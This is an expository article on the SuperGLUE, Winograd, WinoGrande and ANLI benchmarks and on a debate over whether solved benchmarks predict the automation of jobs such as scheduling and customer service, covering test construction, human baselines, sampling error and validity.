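# Forecasting the automation of language tasks from solved benchmarks such as SuperGLUE and the Winograd tests

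## SuperGLUE, the Winograd tests and how models came to pass them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare language models. Around 2020, the best-known English benchmarks were collections of short exercises, such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to, deciding whether one statement follows from another, or answering a question about a passage. Within about three years, models went from scoring well below people on these exercises to scoring roughly the same. Some forecasters have used this progress as evidence about when models could do other language work, such as handling a customer's request. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the tests contained and how models came to pass them.

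A language model is first trained as a neural network to predict words in a very large body of text. Researchers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on many examples of one task, each with its right answer. This changes the model's internal weights and specializes it for that task. In few-shot testing, the weights stay the same, and the model gets only a handful of worked examples in its prompt, followed by the question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, wrote that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, while their own few-shot tests used 10 to 100. They acknowledged that fine-tuned models mostly scored higher, but warned that those scores may exaggerate a model's ability at the underlying task.

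### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, combined nine existing tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs, with private test answers, a public leaderboard and one overall score. The strongest early baseline without pre-training beyond single words scored 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the leading system had reached 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress, though they did not think models had mastered what it was meant to test. On GLUE's diagnostic entailment questions, models scored 0.42 on a correlation scale, while people averaged 0.80.

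SuperGLUE kept GLUE's format but used harder tasks. The team issued a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and looked for ones that most college-educated English speakers could do but systems at the time could not. They tested BERT and a group of people on the candidates and dropped those where BERT scored close to or above the people (on one paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and the people 84%). They excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes. They also required an automatic score that agrees with human judgement, which ruled out some tasks where a system has to generate text.

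Eight tasks survived. Four of them recur throughout the debate about forecasting:

- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is an entailment task: the model decides whether a statement follows from a text. One text reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The statement is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." It happens to be true, but it does not follow from the text, so the right answer is no.
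- WiC (Word-in-Context) concerns word sense. The model sees "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and decides whether "board" has the same meaning in both. It does not.
- COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) concerns cause and effect. Given "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the model picks the likelier cause: the sun was rising, or someone had cut the grass.
- WSC, a version of the Winograd schema challenge, concerns pronouns. Mark tells Pete lies about himself, Pete puts them in his book, and the next sentence reads "He should have been more truthful." The model decides whether "he" is Pete.

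The other four tasks are BoolQ, CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD. The table below gives scores for all eight. The scores for people and BERT come from Wang and colleagues, and the best fine-tuned results of 2020 come from Brown and colleagues. For the three tasks with two measures each, the table shows the mean.

| Task | What the model does | People | BERT, 2019 | Best fine-tuned, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
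| BoolQ | Answers a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Judges whether a writer or speaker is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| COPA | Picks a cause or an effect | 100.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC | Marks each of several answers about a paragraph true or false | 66.9 | 47.0 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD | Fills in a missing name from a news story | 91.5 | 71.7 | 92.9 |
| RTE | Judges whether a statement follows | 93.6 | 71.6 | 92.5 |
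| WiC | Compares two uses of a word | 80.0 | 69.5 | 76.1 |
| WSC | Resolves a pronoun | 100.0 | 64.3 | 93.8 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

The overall SuperGLUE score is the unweighted average of the eight task scores, because Wang and colleagues saw no fair way to weight the tasks. WSC has 146 test questions and ReCoRD about 10,000, so one WSC question affects the overall score nearly seventy times as much as one ReCoRD question.

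The human baseline of 89.8 is the same average taken over estimates of human performance, and no single group of people took the whole test. Four of the estimates (WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD) came from earlier papers. For the other four, the SuperGLUE team hired non-expert workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker practised on up to 30 questions with the answers available, and those who scored at or above the median went on to the real questions. Five workers then answered each of 100 sampled test questions, or all 146 for WSC, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The resulting baseline is fairly noisy.

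### From 69 to 90

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each task and got an average score of 69.0. Extra training on related datasets raised it to 71.5. On WSC, BERT did slightly worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. The team expected the remaining gap of nearly 20 points between BERT and humans to be hard to close.

The gap closed within about a year. By May 2020, when the GPT-3 paper came out, the best fine-tuned average on SuperGLUE was 89.0, and the leading model was T5, a Google system with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but was tested few-shot, with 32 examples per task, and averaged 71.8. That is about the level of BERT with its extra training, although GPT-3's results varied widely from task to task.

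*DeBERTa* (2020) describes the first model to pass the human average. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and again relied on fine-tuning. The score usually quoted for it, 90.3, came from a combination of several DeBERTa models in January 2021. Its developers called the result a milestone toward general AI, but said in the same passage that the model was nowhere near human-level understanding of language.

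A model could overtake the human average on SuperGLUE while people were still better at most of its tasks. The best fine-tuned results of 2020 were less than a point below the human average, yet they beat people on only three tasks (BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD) and trailed on the other five, including all four illustrated above. Most of their advantage on those three came from MultiRC, where people had scored only 66.9.

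### The Winograd schema challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the pronoun task in SuperGLUE in 2010 as a substitute for the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. He thought the Turing test rewarded the wrong things, because the machine has to pretend to be somebody and can fill the conversation with jokes and evasions. He also objected that judges disagree about who has won. Contests based on the Turing test had produced winners that nobody in the field considered intelligent. Levesque wanted a test that anyone could mark and that a machine could not pass by using tricks.

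Hector Levesque modeled the Winograd schema on a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In the first, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. The second replaces "feared" with "advocated", which makes "they" mean the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, with an ambiguous pronoun whose referent switches when one word (occasionally two) is changed.

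*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the further rules. Both sentences must read so naturally that a person hardly notices the ambiguity. The meanings of the words alone must not reveal what the pronoun refers to. This rule excludes a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. Simple word association must not reveal it either. A sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast breaks this rule, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

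The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. Any rule of thumb that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences. That answer is right for only one of them, so the rule scores 50% on average. Levesque reasoned that a program scoring well above 50% must be responding to the changed word, and that this required everyday knowledge of what councils fear and what demonstrators want.

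Winograd schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the collection, at about three schemas an hour. The set researchers normally use has 273 sentences. At the challenge's only formal contest, in 2016, the best of six entries got 58% on a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, most of them from published prose. People score about 90% on problems like these. The organisers cancelled a second contest, planned for 2018, because too few teams wanted to enter.

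Language models then overtook the programs that earlier teams had built from hand-written knowledge. A 2018 system scored 63.7% on the 273 sentences. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% by fine-tuning BERT on similar pronoun problems, and by November the record was 90.1%.

### WinoGrande and adversarial filtering

The 90.1% result came from an attempt to build a harder test. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were getting Winograd sentences right by using patterns the sentences' writers had left in by accident. They set out to build a far larger collection and remove such patterns automatically.

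They paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences, giving each writer a random how-to article as a prompt so that topics would vary. This produced about 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one, and 53,000 survived. Then came adversarial filtering, which in its plain form means keeping only questions that a chosen model answers wrongly. The version in WinoGrande is milder and runs as follows:

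1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and throw those questions away.
2. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of the embeddings, and have each one predict the answers to the questions it has not seen.
4. Give every question a score, the share of those predictions that were right, and delete up to 500 of the highest scorers, provided they reach 75%.
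5. Repeat until a round finds fewer than 500 questions to delete, or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

The filter deleted questions that a crude classifier could answer, because they probably contained a giveaway. One deleted pair had William on the beginners' climbing wall and Jason on the advanced one, and asked who was weak in one question and who was strong in the other. Both can be answered by matching "weak" with "beginners'" and "strong" with "advanced". The filter left 12,282 questions. The full set has about 44,000, including deleted questions that the team kept for training.

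People got 94.0% of the filtered test questions right. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions and only about 59% after training on 800. After fine-tuning on WinoGrande, the same model set the record of 90.1% on the original 273 Winograd sentences. Sakaguchi and colleagues suggested that the model might have learned transferable common sense, or that the older test might be full of the patterns they had tried to filter out.

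Kocijan and colleagues criticize the filtered set. By their count, 56% of its questions no longer have their paired question, which removes the safeguard of pairing. Many can still be answered by word association. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader has to say who had terrible nerves.

Later scores on the two tests are listed below. Those up to 2021 come from Kocijan and colleagues and Brown and colleagues, and the rest come from *WinoWhat* (2025), a study that paraphrased WinoGrande questions.

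| System | Year | Winograd, 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2019 | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 2020 | 88.6 | 77.7 |
| Unicorn (T5, fine-tuned) | 2021 | – | 91.3 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 2023 | – | 87.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2023 | – | 80.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 2024 | – | 83.7 |
| People | | 92.1 to 96.5 | 94.0 |

Small differences in the last column mean little, because some scores come from the private test set and others from the public validation set. Still, GPT-4 scored below a fine-tuned specialist model from two years earlier, even though GPT-4 is far more capable in general.

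### ANLI

WinoGrande used a program to find the easy questions, while ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) used people. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each crowd worker a short text and a target label specifying whether the worker's statement should follow from the text, contradict it, or do neither. The worker wrote a statement to fit the label, and a model immediately guessed the label. If the model guessed correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model guessed wrong, two more people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

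One of the texts describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and left with the crowd chanting its name. The worker stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the text, but the model chose "neither".

After each round the team trained a stronger model, partly on the new questions, and gave it to the workers. The workers tried to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The development and test questions are all statements that fooled a model and passed the human check. The models became harder to fool, with confirmed errors falling from about 18% of the statements written in the first round to 8 or 9% in the later rounds.

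A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds of ANLI scored 73.8% on the first round's test, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third, where guessing gives 33%. The same model scored 92.6% on SNLI, an older, standard entailment test. On the third round, GPT-3, tested few-shot, closed almost half the gap between chance and the best result, while its smaller versions did no better than chance. By 2020, fine-tuned models were close to human scores on RTE, but the RoBERTa model still got more than half the questions in ANLI's second and third rounds wrong.

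### What "solved" means

A benchmark is solved when models score at or above the published human baseline, or so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. SuperGLUE has met this definition since DeBERTa. The original Winograd set is harder to classify, because the model score of 90.1% is below two published human baselines, 92.1% and 96.5%, but above a third, 86.5%, whose method nobody has described. On WinoGrande, the Unicorn system scored below humans, but within three points of them. ANLI was far from solved when it was released.

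The word "solved" also doesn't specify how the model was prepared for the test. In the spring of 2020, fine-tuned models had all but solved SuperGLUE, while GPT-3, given 32 examples per task, was still 18 points short. That difference matters a lot for forecasting, because an employer who wants a new task done may have thousands of labelled examples or only a paragraph of instructions.

In March 2025, *WinoWhat* described WinoGrande as a frequent choice for evaluating new models, but its most recent example was Gemma 2, from 2024. This shows that the test was in use up to about the start of 2025. It does not show whether laboratories kept reporting it for the flagship models of 2025 and 2026.

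### The defeat of the challenge

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped Levesque build the challenge, and their co-author Kocijan had helped to beat it.

Some colleagues had predicted this. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and would not address the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did.

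Kocijan and colleagues trace the failure to two assumptions. The first was that a system able to solve Winograd schemas would have common sense in general. The second was that because people use everyday knowledge to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to do the same. Large models instead used patterns in enormous quantities of text. Part of the evidence is that systems that picked the right referent often could not pick the correct explanation for it from several options. The collection of schemas was also narrow. It has almost nothing on what one person knows about another's beliefs, for instance, so even a perfect score would have been evidence of only some kinds of common sense.

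"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" describes systems from about 2022 and earlier, so its broader claims about what models lack have held up less well. It also acknowledges that one of the critical studies it relies on examined only models with task-specific training, and that a model able to solve the existing schemas would quite possibly solve new ones on subjects the collection misses. None of this affects the point that the test was a stand-in for common sense. Nobody had shown beforehand that a system able to resolve the pronouns would also have the rest of common sense, and the systems that succeeded in 2019 did not have it.

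They doubt that any benchmark made of many short instances of one simple task could do better. They would rather see a system read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Such tests are much harder to mark automatically, and SuperGLUE only included tasks that could be marked that way.

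## The argument from solved benchmarks to automation

Benchmark tasks such as matching pronouns with nouns are not jobs in themselves, so predicting automation from high scores on SuperGLUE or WinoGrande requires a further argument. Lukas Finnveden made one in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He mostly projected how test scores would rise if developers built larger models of the same kind as GPT-3, but he also discussed more briefly what very high scores would mean. He expected that a model with near-perfect scores could "quite easily be adapted to automating lots of specific tasks", including customer service, personal assistant work and research assistant work.

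A natural language processing researcher who had worked on GLUE disputed this in the comments. Finnveden explained much of his reasoning only in the long exchange that followed, so the argument below combines the post with his comments.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Finnveden did not number his premises. Put in order, they are:

1. If a model has seen only a few examples from a benchmark, the benchmark's questions are a fair sample of all the questions one could ask it.
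2. A model that answers those questions can also answer other language questions of similar difficulty.
3. People can judge which questions are of similar difficulty without systematic error.
4. Many jobs break into subtasks (single questions or decisions) that are no harder than the benchmark questions.

The conclusion is that a model that solves the benchmarks can be adapted to do those jobs.

The premise that benchmark questions are a fair sample depends on how much the model was trained on the benchmark. Fine-tuning can teach a model patterns that work only on one dataset. A model tested few-shot has little chance to learn these, and must rely on what it learned from text in general. Even so, "fair sample" is generous, because SuperGLUE's questions are not a random sample of the things people might ask a computer, and the SuperGLUE team deliberately chose tasks that BERT did badly. Finnveden's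 point is better read as a claim that a model's few-shot score should resemble its score on questions left out of the benchmark, because it was not trained narrowly for the ones included.

Finnveden called the premise about similar questions his default assumption. He reasoned that a model tested few-shot applies the same rules of thumb to every task. If those rules work on dozens of varied benchmarks, they probably work on other tasks of comparable difficulty. He did not mind whether the model reasons its way to an answer or finds it by statistics, and had written earlier in the post that exactly how a model does its tasks no longer matters once it can do enough different ones.

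The premise about difficulty is modest. Finnveden accepted that people are poor at telling which questions a language model will find hard, and claimed only that their mistakes go in both directions. When a benchmark question and another question are equally hard for a model, he thought he was equally likely to rate either one as harder. If that is right, the errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, although any one comparison may be badly wrong. The errors may not balance in this way if researchers pick benchmark questions because models fail them.

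Finnveden considered breaking jobs into subtasks, and claimed that many personal assistant tasks, and many systems for controlling well-designed software in plain English, need no more understanding than the benchmarks test. He imagined asking questions about sentences from ordinary conversations, such as what a pronoun refers to, whether one statement contradicts another, what the speaker will say next, or whether the speaker is asking for a cheeseburger. He thought the comparison was trivial for pronouns, because the writers of Winograd sentences looked for ambiguity, while people in conversation do not. He guessed that a score of 90% on most of the benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% on the same kinds of questions in ordinary conversation.

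Finnveden used "solves the benchmarks" to mean that a single model reaches human performance on almost all the tests in the GPT-3 paper, with at most 100 examples from each. The tests fall into eleven categories, including translation, arithmetic, reading comprehension and ANLI as well as SuperGLUE and the Winograd tests. No model came close to this standard in 2020. The systems near the human average on SuperGLUE did not count because they were fine-tuned, and GPT-3 was still well below that average.

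The argument does not imply that a job cannot be automated if a model fails the benchmarks. Finnveden described one possible route to automating these jobs and expected companies to take whichever route was cheapest. He thought that models of GPT-3's size could already automate some of the tasks with enough engineering and fine-tuning.

### The subtask procedure

Late in the exchange, Finnveden turned the argument into a rough procedure. To forecast whether a model can do a job, the forecaster lists the job's subtasks and judges whether each seems easier or harder than the questions models have already solved. The forecaster may also use knowledge of what the tests contain, for example that the model can generally work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. If every subtask seems easier than the solved questions, the forecaster predicts that a developer could adapt the model to the job.

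In an invented example, a manager named Amir writes to a scheduling assistant built on a language model: "Maria told Ruth she can't make Thursday. Please move our meeting to Friday at ten." The assistant emails both women. Maria accepts. Ruth replies: "Friday is my daughter's graduation, but I'm free most of next week."

| Subtask | Most similar benchmark | Easier or harder than the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
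| Work out who "she" is | WSC | Easier |
| Decide whether Ruth has turned down Friday | RTE | About the same |
| Pick the next step from a written list | COPA | About the same |
| Realize that these are the questions to ask | None | No answer |
| Make the change in the calendar program | None | No answer |
| Know whether next week would suit Amir's purpose | None | No answer |

The pronoun is the clearest case. "She" almost certainly refers to Maria, and Amir was not trying to write a confusing sentence, so a model that can handle Winograd schemas should be able to interpret it correctly.

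Ruth's reply takes more thought because she never says no. An RTE question would be whether "Ruth cannot meet at ten on Friday" follows from her email. Most people would read the email as a refusal, but a strict reader could object that the graduation might be in the afternoon. That objection matters because RTE tests what follows from the text, as the example about Christopher Reeve's accident showed. The assistant has to work out what Ruth is trying to tell Amir, which is a slightly different question. The two questions seem about equally hard, but they can have different right answers.

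The choice of action resembles a COPA question if somebody has written out the options: confirm Friday without Ruth, offer everyone some times next week, or ask Amir first. Each COPA question comes with two options, one better than the other, but in the office whoever does the job has to come up with them. Finnveden recognized this problem, writing that his procedure assumes some way of dividing a job into subtasks, and that one of the subtasks is to figure out which subtask the model should be working on at any moment. No question in SuperGLUE tests this, since each one comes with its task already fixed.

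Finnveden acknowledged another gap, which the calendar change illustrates. The further a job is from predicting internet text, the more fine-tuning a model will need, and forecasters have to allow for that. An instruction that moves the right event, keeps the right guests and sends the right notices is fairly different from ordinary prose. He also said that forecasters would need a sense of how 50 examples in a prompt, which show the exact form of question and answer, compare with 5,000 fine-tuning examples of similar but not identical situations. A company might have 5,000 old scheduling emails, but hardly any about graduations. Forecasters can't tell how much those emails would help a model by comparing the difficulty of single questions.

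Not knowing Amir's purpose makes the question hard in a different way from a Winograd schema. If he needs the meeting before a deadline on Monday, next week is too late and he would rather go ahead without Ruth. Neither email mentions a deadline, so even a perfect reader of English could only guess, though anyone who knew about the deadline could answer at once. The assistant could ask Amir, but it would first have to recognize that it lacks this information.

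The procedure therefore works best on the parts of a job that already look like benchmark questions. A forecaster who lists only those parts will get an encouraging result and cannot tell from the list that anything is missing.

### Finnveden's qualifications

Finnveden wrote that he would not be very impressed if a fine-tuned model reached human performance on any one of the benchmarks, because hidden statistical patterns in a dataset often let models solve it surprisingly fast. He explained in the comments that fine-tuning becomes more powerful as a task gets narrower, and that most benchmarks are narrower than the work people want to automate. He therefore gave little weight to trends in fine-tuned scores, and could accept the researcher's observation that a fine-tuned T5 had roughly matched people on SuperGLUE without obviously transforming the economy.

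Finnveden expected companies to use fine-tuning to automate real work. He did not believe anyone would automate a job by giving even a very powerful model a description and ten examples. Real tasks vary more than benchmark tasks, so each example may be long and a prompt may need many of them. Fine-tuning would also make automation possible long before few-shot prompting did, and companies would have no good reason to wait for few-shot prompting to catch up. He thought the training might even use people's feedback on the model's work directly as a reward.

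These two positions are consistent if a few-shot score is used only to measure what a model has learned in general, before the developer fine-tunes it for a job. The extra training would make a benchmark score misleading, but it is useful in deployment because an employer wants a scheduling assistant to be unusually good at scheduling.

In Finnveden's view, the completion of any task is some evidence about whether a model can complete another. He did not think benchmarks were special, but they are convenient to look at because researchers record progress on them. A dated record of when models first managed various office chores would serve the same purpose, perhaps better.

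Finnveden also doubted that any score on these tests would be much direct evidence of a model's ability to make long-term plans, understand particular people deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. He completely agreed with the researcher that high benchmark scores would not be enough for a model to replace journalists, managers, accountants or engineers. He did not expect even a GPT-3 trained with a million times as much computation to do those jobs as well as a person.

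### The strong claim and the weak claim

The much stronger of the two claims in the exchange is that a model that solves the benchmarks can be adapted to a particular job, such as routine scheduling. This claim depends on all four premises. It fails for any job with a necessary subtask that the model cannot do, however well the model does the rest.

The weak claim is that solving the benchmarks should raise one's estimate of what models can do. Finnveden said that if somebody told him models would reach near-perfect scores on a benchmark in 2022, using fewer than 100 examples, he would revise his view of progress in machine learning differently than if the date were 2032. One such report might not change his view much, but reports about dozens of benchmarks would.

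Probability theory shows how little the weak claim requires. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some future model can handle routine scheduling, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster also thinks that a model able to do the job would be three times as likely to solve a certain benchmark as a model unable to do it. The model then solves the benchmark. The odds are multiplied by three and become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Had the forecaster thought both kinds of model equally likely to succeed, the estimate would have stayed at 20%. Any ratio above one makes the result count as evidence. (These numbers are only for illustration, and neither side in the exchange proposed any.)

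By the same calculation, a long list of solved benchmarks adds only limited evidence. Models that solve one reading test usually solve similar ones, so the second success deserves a smaller adjustment than the first. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by three for each of SuperGLUE's eight tasks would become almost certain that scheduling will be automated, by counting much of the same evidence eight times.

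The weak claim is much easier to defend but less useful to an employer. A rise from 20% to 43% is a good reason to run a trial, but it does not show whether the assistant can cope with Ruth's email or which jobs will be automated first. In the post, Finnveden made a hedged version of the strong claim when he wrote that his basic expectation was that such a model would be adapted to customer service. By the end of the comments, he was mostly defending the weak claim.

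### The case against

The researcher began with the purpose of benchmarks, which is to compare current systems. A test becomes popular if it is easy to run, simple methods get reasonable initial scores and small improvements are likely to change the score. When models reach the top of the scale, researchers study how they got there and use what they learn to build the next test. Most benchmarks were never meant to support conclusions beyond their own data. The researcher thought the few that were, such as the Turing test and the Winograd schema challenge, had failed to measure the abilities they were meant to represent.

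On this account, a solved benchmark is mainly a sign that the test no longer measures what it was meant to measure. Nobody can define language understanding exactly, so benchmark designers write questions that seem to require it. The difference between answering those questions and understanding language hardly matters while scores are low, but it becomes obvious when models score near the maximum and still fail in ordinary use.

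The researcher's main example was the Penn Treebank, a large collection of *Wall Street Journal* text from the 1980s in which linguists had annotated the grammatical structure of each sentence. Many researchers hoped that producing these structures would give a program a foundation for higher levels of understanding. Programs eventually made fewer errors than the estimated number of mistakes in the human annotations. But they had learned only to output diagrams of sentences, not how a different grammatical structure changes what a sentence means. Later systems mostly did without the diagrams.

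From there the objections divide according to the premise they attack.

The researcher argued that benchmark questions are not a fair sample, because most sets of reading and question-answering problems are probably easier than what real users would ask. Few-shot testing does not remove the problem, because a handful of examples can never fully specify a task. People fill the gaps by working out what the other person means, whereas GPT-3 treats the prompt as found text and predicts how it would continue, and in unusual cases the result may depend on small details of the wording. The developer therefore has to choose representative prompts instead of representative training examples. The researcher agreed with Finnveden, however, that few-shot solutions should be much more general than fine-tuned ones.

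There are two objections to inferring from benchmark results that a model can answer other questions of similar difficulty. First, on RTE and WiC, and probably on MultiRC and BoolQ, the annotators who set the human baseline worked without any practical context and often disagreed. Matching them shows only that a model is about as reliable as they were, and an employer who cared about the result would not have trusted them either. This is the problem of the noise ceiling, the score above which a test can no longer separate systems because its own answers are ambiguous or wrong. Second, entailment models that scored well on a standard dataset called MultiNLI gave inconsistent answers to seemingly easy questions within five minutes of casual use.

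The researcher also doubted people's judgements of difficulty, because people estimate how hard a question is by imagining how they would solve it themselves, and a model may solve it differently. Finnveden had made nearly the same observation in his post, but he treated the resulting errors as noise around a correct average, while the researcher thought people would regularly overestimate what a model's success shows.

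The researcher's longest reply addressed the premise that jobs break into such questions. The researcher said that people do agree about the answers on WSC, CB and COPA, but that the tasks are so artificial and basic that turning them into something useful is still a major challenge. A customer service worker has to operate complicated company software, which requires a series of commands rather than a choice among two or three labels. Workers also meet situations that nobody foresaw. Even the instruction "recognize birds" doesn't specify whether cartoon birds count, and instructions for language work leave far more unspecified. Finnveden answered that controlling software seemed easier to him than natural language. He thought that once a model could handle most of the ambiguity in what people say, the rest should take less than a year of engineering.

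The researcher saw some merit in the approach. Their own work used question answering as a stand-in for more complex language tasks, and they thought that breaking customer service into such questions might make real progress. They expected the last tenth of the work to need software design and detailed knowledge of the business. They also thought it acceptable to extrapolate from a test that is already close to a business need. BoolQ is partly such a case, because its questions came from real searches and search engine users tolerate some wrong answers.

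Finnveden joked that calling the Turing test "gameable" was just calling it easy. The researcher replied that the difference between the two was one of the main points in dispute. Easy and gameable tests can't be told apart by score alone. A model that passes an easy test has the ability in question, which turned out to be less demanding than people thought. If the test is gameable, a model can pass without the ability, so its success is a poor guide to any other task that needs it.

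Even the weak claim did not bring full agreement. The researcher expected SuperGLUE scores and the economic value of language systems to rise together as machine learning improved, and the weak claim requires only some correlation between them. But the researcher saw no reason to think that solving SuperGLUE would signal a sudden jump in productivity, any more than solving the Penn Treebank had. Finnveden did not think that automating scheduling and routine customer service would by itself transform the economy.

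## Benchmark questions as a sample of what a model can do

Finnveden's first premise is that benchmark questions are a fair sample of all the questions one could ask a model, as long as the model has seen only a few of them. A small sample can give a result that is too high or too low by chance, which statisticians call sampling error. A sample can also mislead if the sampling frame, the list from which it comes, leaves out part of the population. A larger sample from the same frame will leave out that part too.

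SuperGLUE's sampling error is easy to estimate and fairly small on most tasks, but its sampling frame is a much greater obstacle to forecasting.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of all the questions that could have been written for a test in the same way. If the test contains n of those questions, chosen independently, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). WSC has 146 test questions, so the standard error for a score of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1/146), or about 2.5 percentage points. The true share is usually within two standard errors of the score, which in this case means between about 85% and 95%. ReCoRD has about 10,000 test questions, so its standard error at the same score is 0.3 points.

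The formula gives too small a result when questions are related. MultiRC's test set has 1,800 answers to mark true or false, belonging to only 166 questions. A model that misreads a paragraph may get several answers wrong, so the test is less informative than 1,800 separate questions would be.

Human scores often contain more sampling error than model scores, because people usually answered only part of the test. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0% on 100 sampled questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The best fine-tuned model of 2020 scored 91.0%, so its lead over people could easily be chance. On COPA, people got all 100 sampled questions right, but a group that gets 3% of such questions wrong would have a perfect score on about one sample in twenty.

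*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The sampling frame

If somebody wrote 10,000 more Winograd sentences and the model again scored 90%, the standard error would fall to 0.3 points. But a manager would learn nothing about whether the model could handle Ruth's email about her daughter's graduation, because none of the new sentences is a scheduling email.

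Michael Kane, a researcher in educational testing, separates two steps in interpreting a test score. Generalization goes from the questions on the test to all the questions the same procedure could have produced. Extrapolation goes from there to a different domain, such as performance in a job. Longer tests and standard errors help only with generalization. Extrapolation needs other evidence, such as a study comparing people's test scores with how well they later did the work.

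Finnveden's premise combines a generalization with an extrapolation. It is fairly safe to generalize that few-shot scores would hold up on new questions of the same type. The claim that these scores represent "all the questions one could ask" is an extrapolation, so it needs support from the other premises, about similar difficulty and how jobs break into subtasks.

The industrial psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell drew a related distinction for hiring in "Signs, Samples, and Criteria" (1968). An employer can look for a sign of an applicant's underlying ability, such as a high score on an intelligence test, or take a sample of the work itself, such as an hour of typing from an applicant for a typist's job. Wernimont and Campbell favored samples, because past behavior in similar conditions is a good guide to future behavior.

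In their terms, a Winograd score is a sign, whereas a hundred old scheduling emails, with a record of what the assistant should have done, would be a sample. A sign is useful only while it predicts performance on the work, and one that does so for people may not do so for models. Any adult who can resolve the pronoun in the sentence about the councilmen also knows a great deal about permits and demonstrations. Kocijan and colleagues found that the systems of 2019 could resolve such pronouns without having the rest of common sense.

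AI researchers have recently begun using the vocabulary of psychological testing to discuss these problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. It recommends checking whether scores on different tests of one construct rise and fall together, and whether the pattern separates that construct from others. These checks are useful, but they compare benchmarks only with each other, so a group of tests could pass both and still be a poor guide to scheduling. Bean and colleagues list other kinds of validity that are more directly relevant to forecasts, including predictive validity (whether a score predicts later performance) and ecological validity (whether the test resembles real settings).

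### How questions get into a benchmark

The way benchmark questions are chosen can make a test harder or easier than ordinary use. Finnveden emphasized that researchers choose difficult and ambiguous questions, so he thought a score of 90% on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues considered two pronoun tasks for SuperGLUE, the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) and GAP. GAP uses passages from Wikipedia, which were not written as puzzles, and asks which of two names, if either, a pronoun refers to. BERT scored 91.0 out of 100 on GAP, and people scored 94.9. The team dropped GAP because the scores were so close, and kept WSC, where BERT scored 64.3 and people 100. The two tasks use different measures, so their scores are only roughly comparable. But someone who saw only BERT's WSC score would have badly underestimated how well it handled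 pronouns in an encyclopedia.

A made-up example shows how Finnveden's guess could be right. Suppose that 95% of the pronouns in office email are obvious and 5% are as hard as Winograd sentences, and that a model gets 99.5% of the obvious ones and 90% of the hard ones right. Its overall score is 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 99%.

The researcher flatly disagreed with the guess, because nobody uses a benchmark that is too hard to make progress on. SuperGLUE also had to have simple inputs and outputs, so that developers could test one general model on every task.

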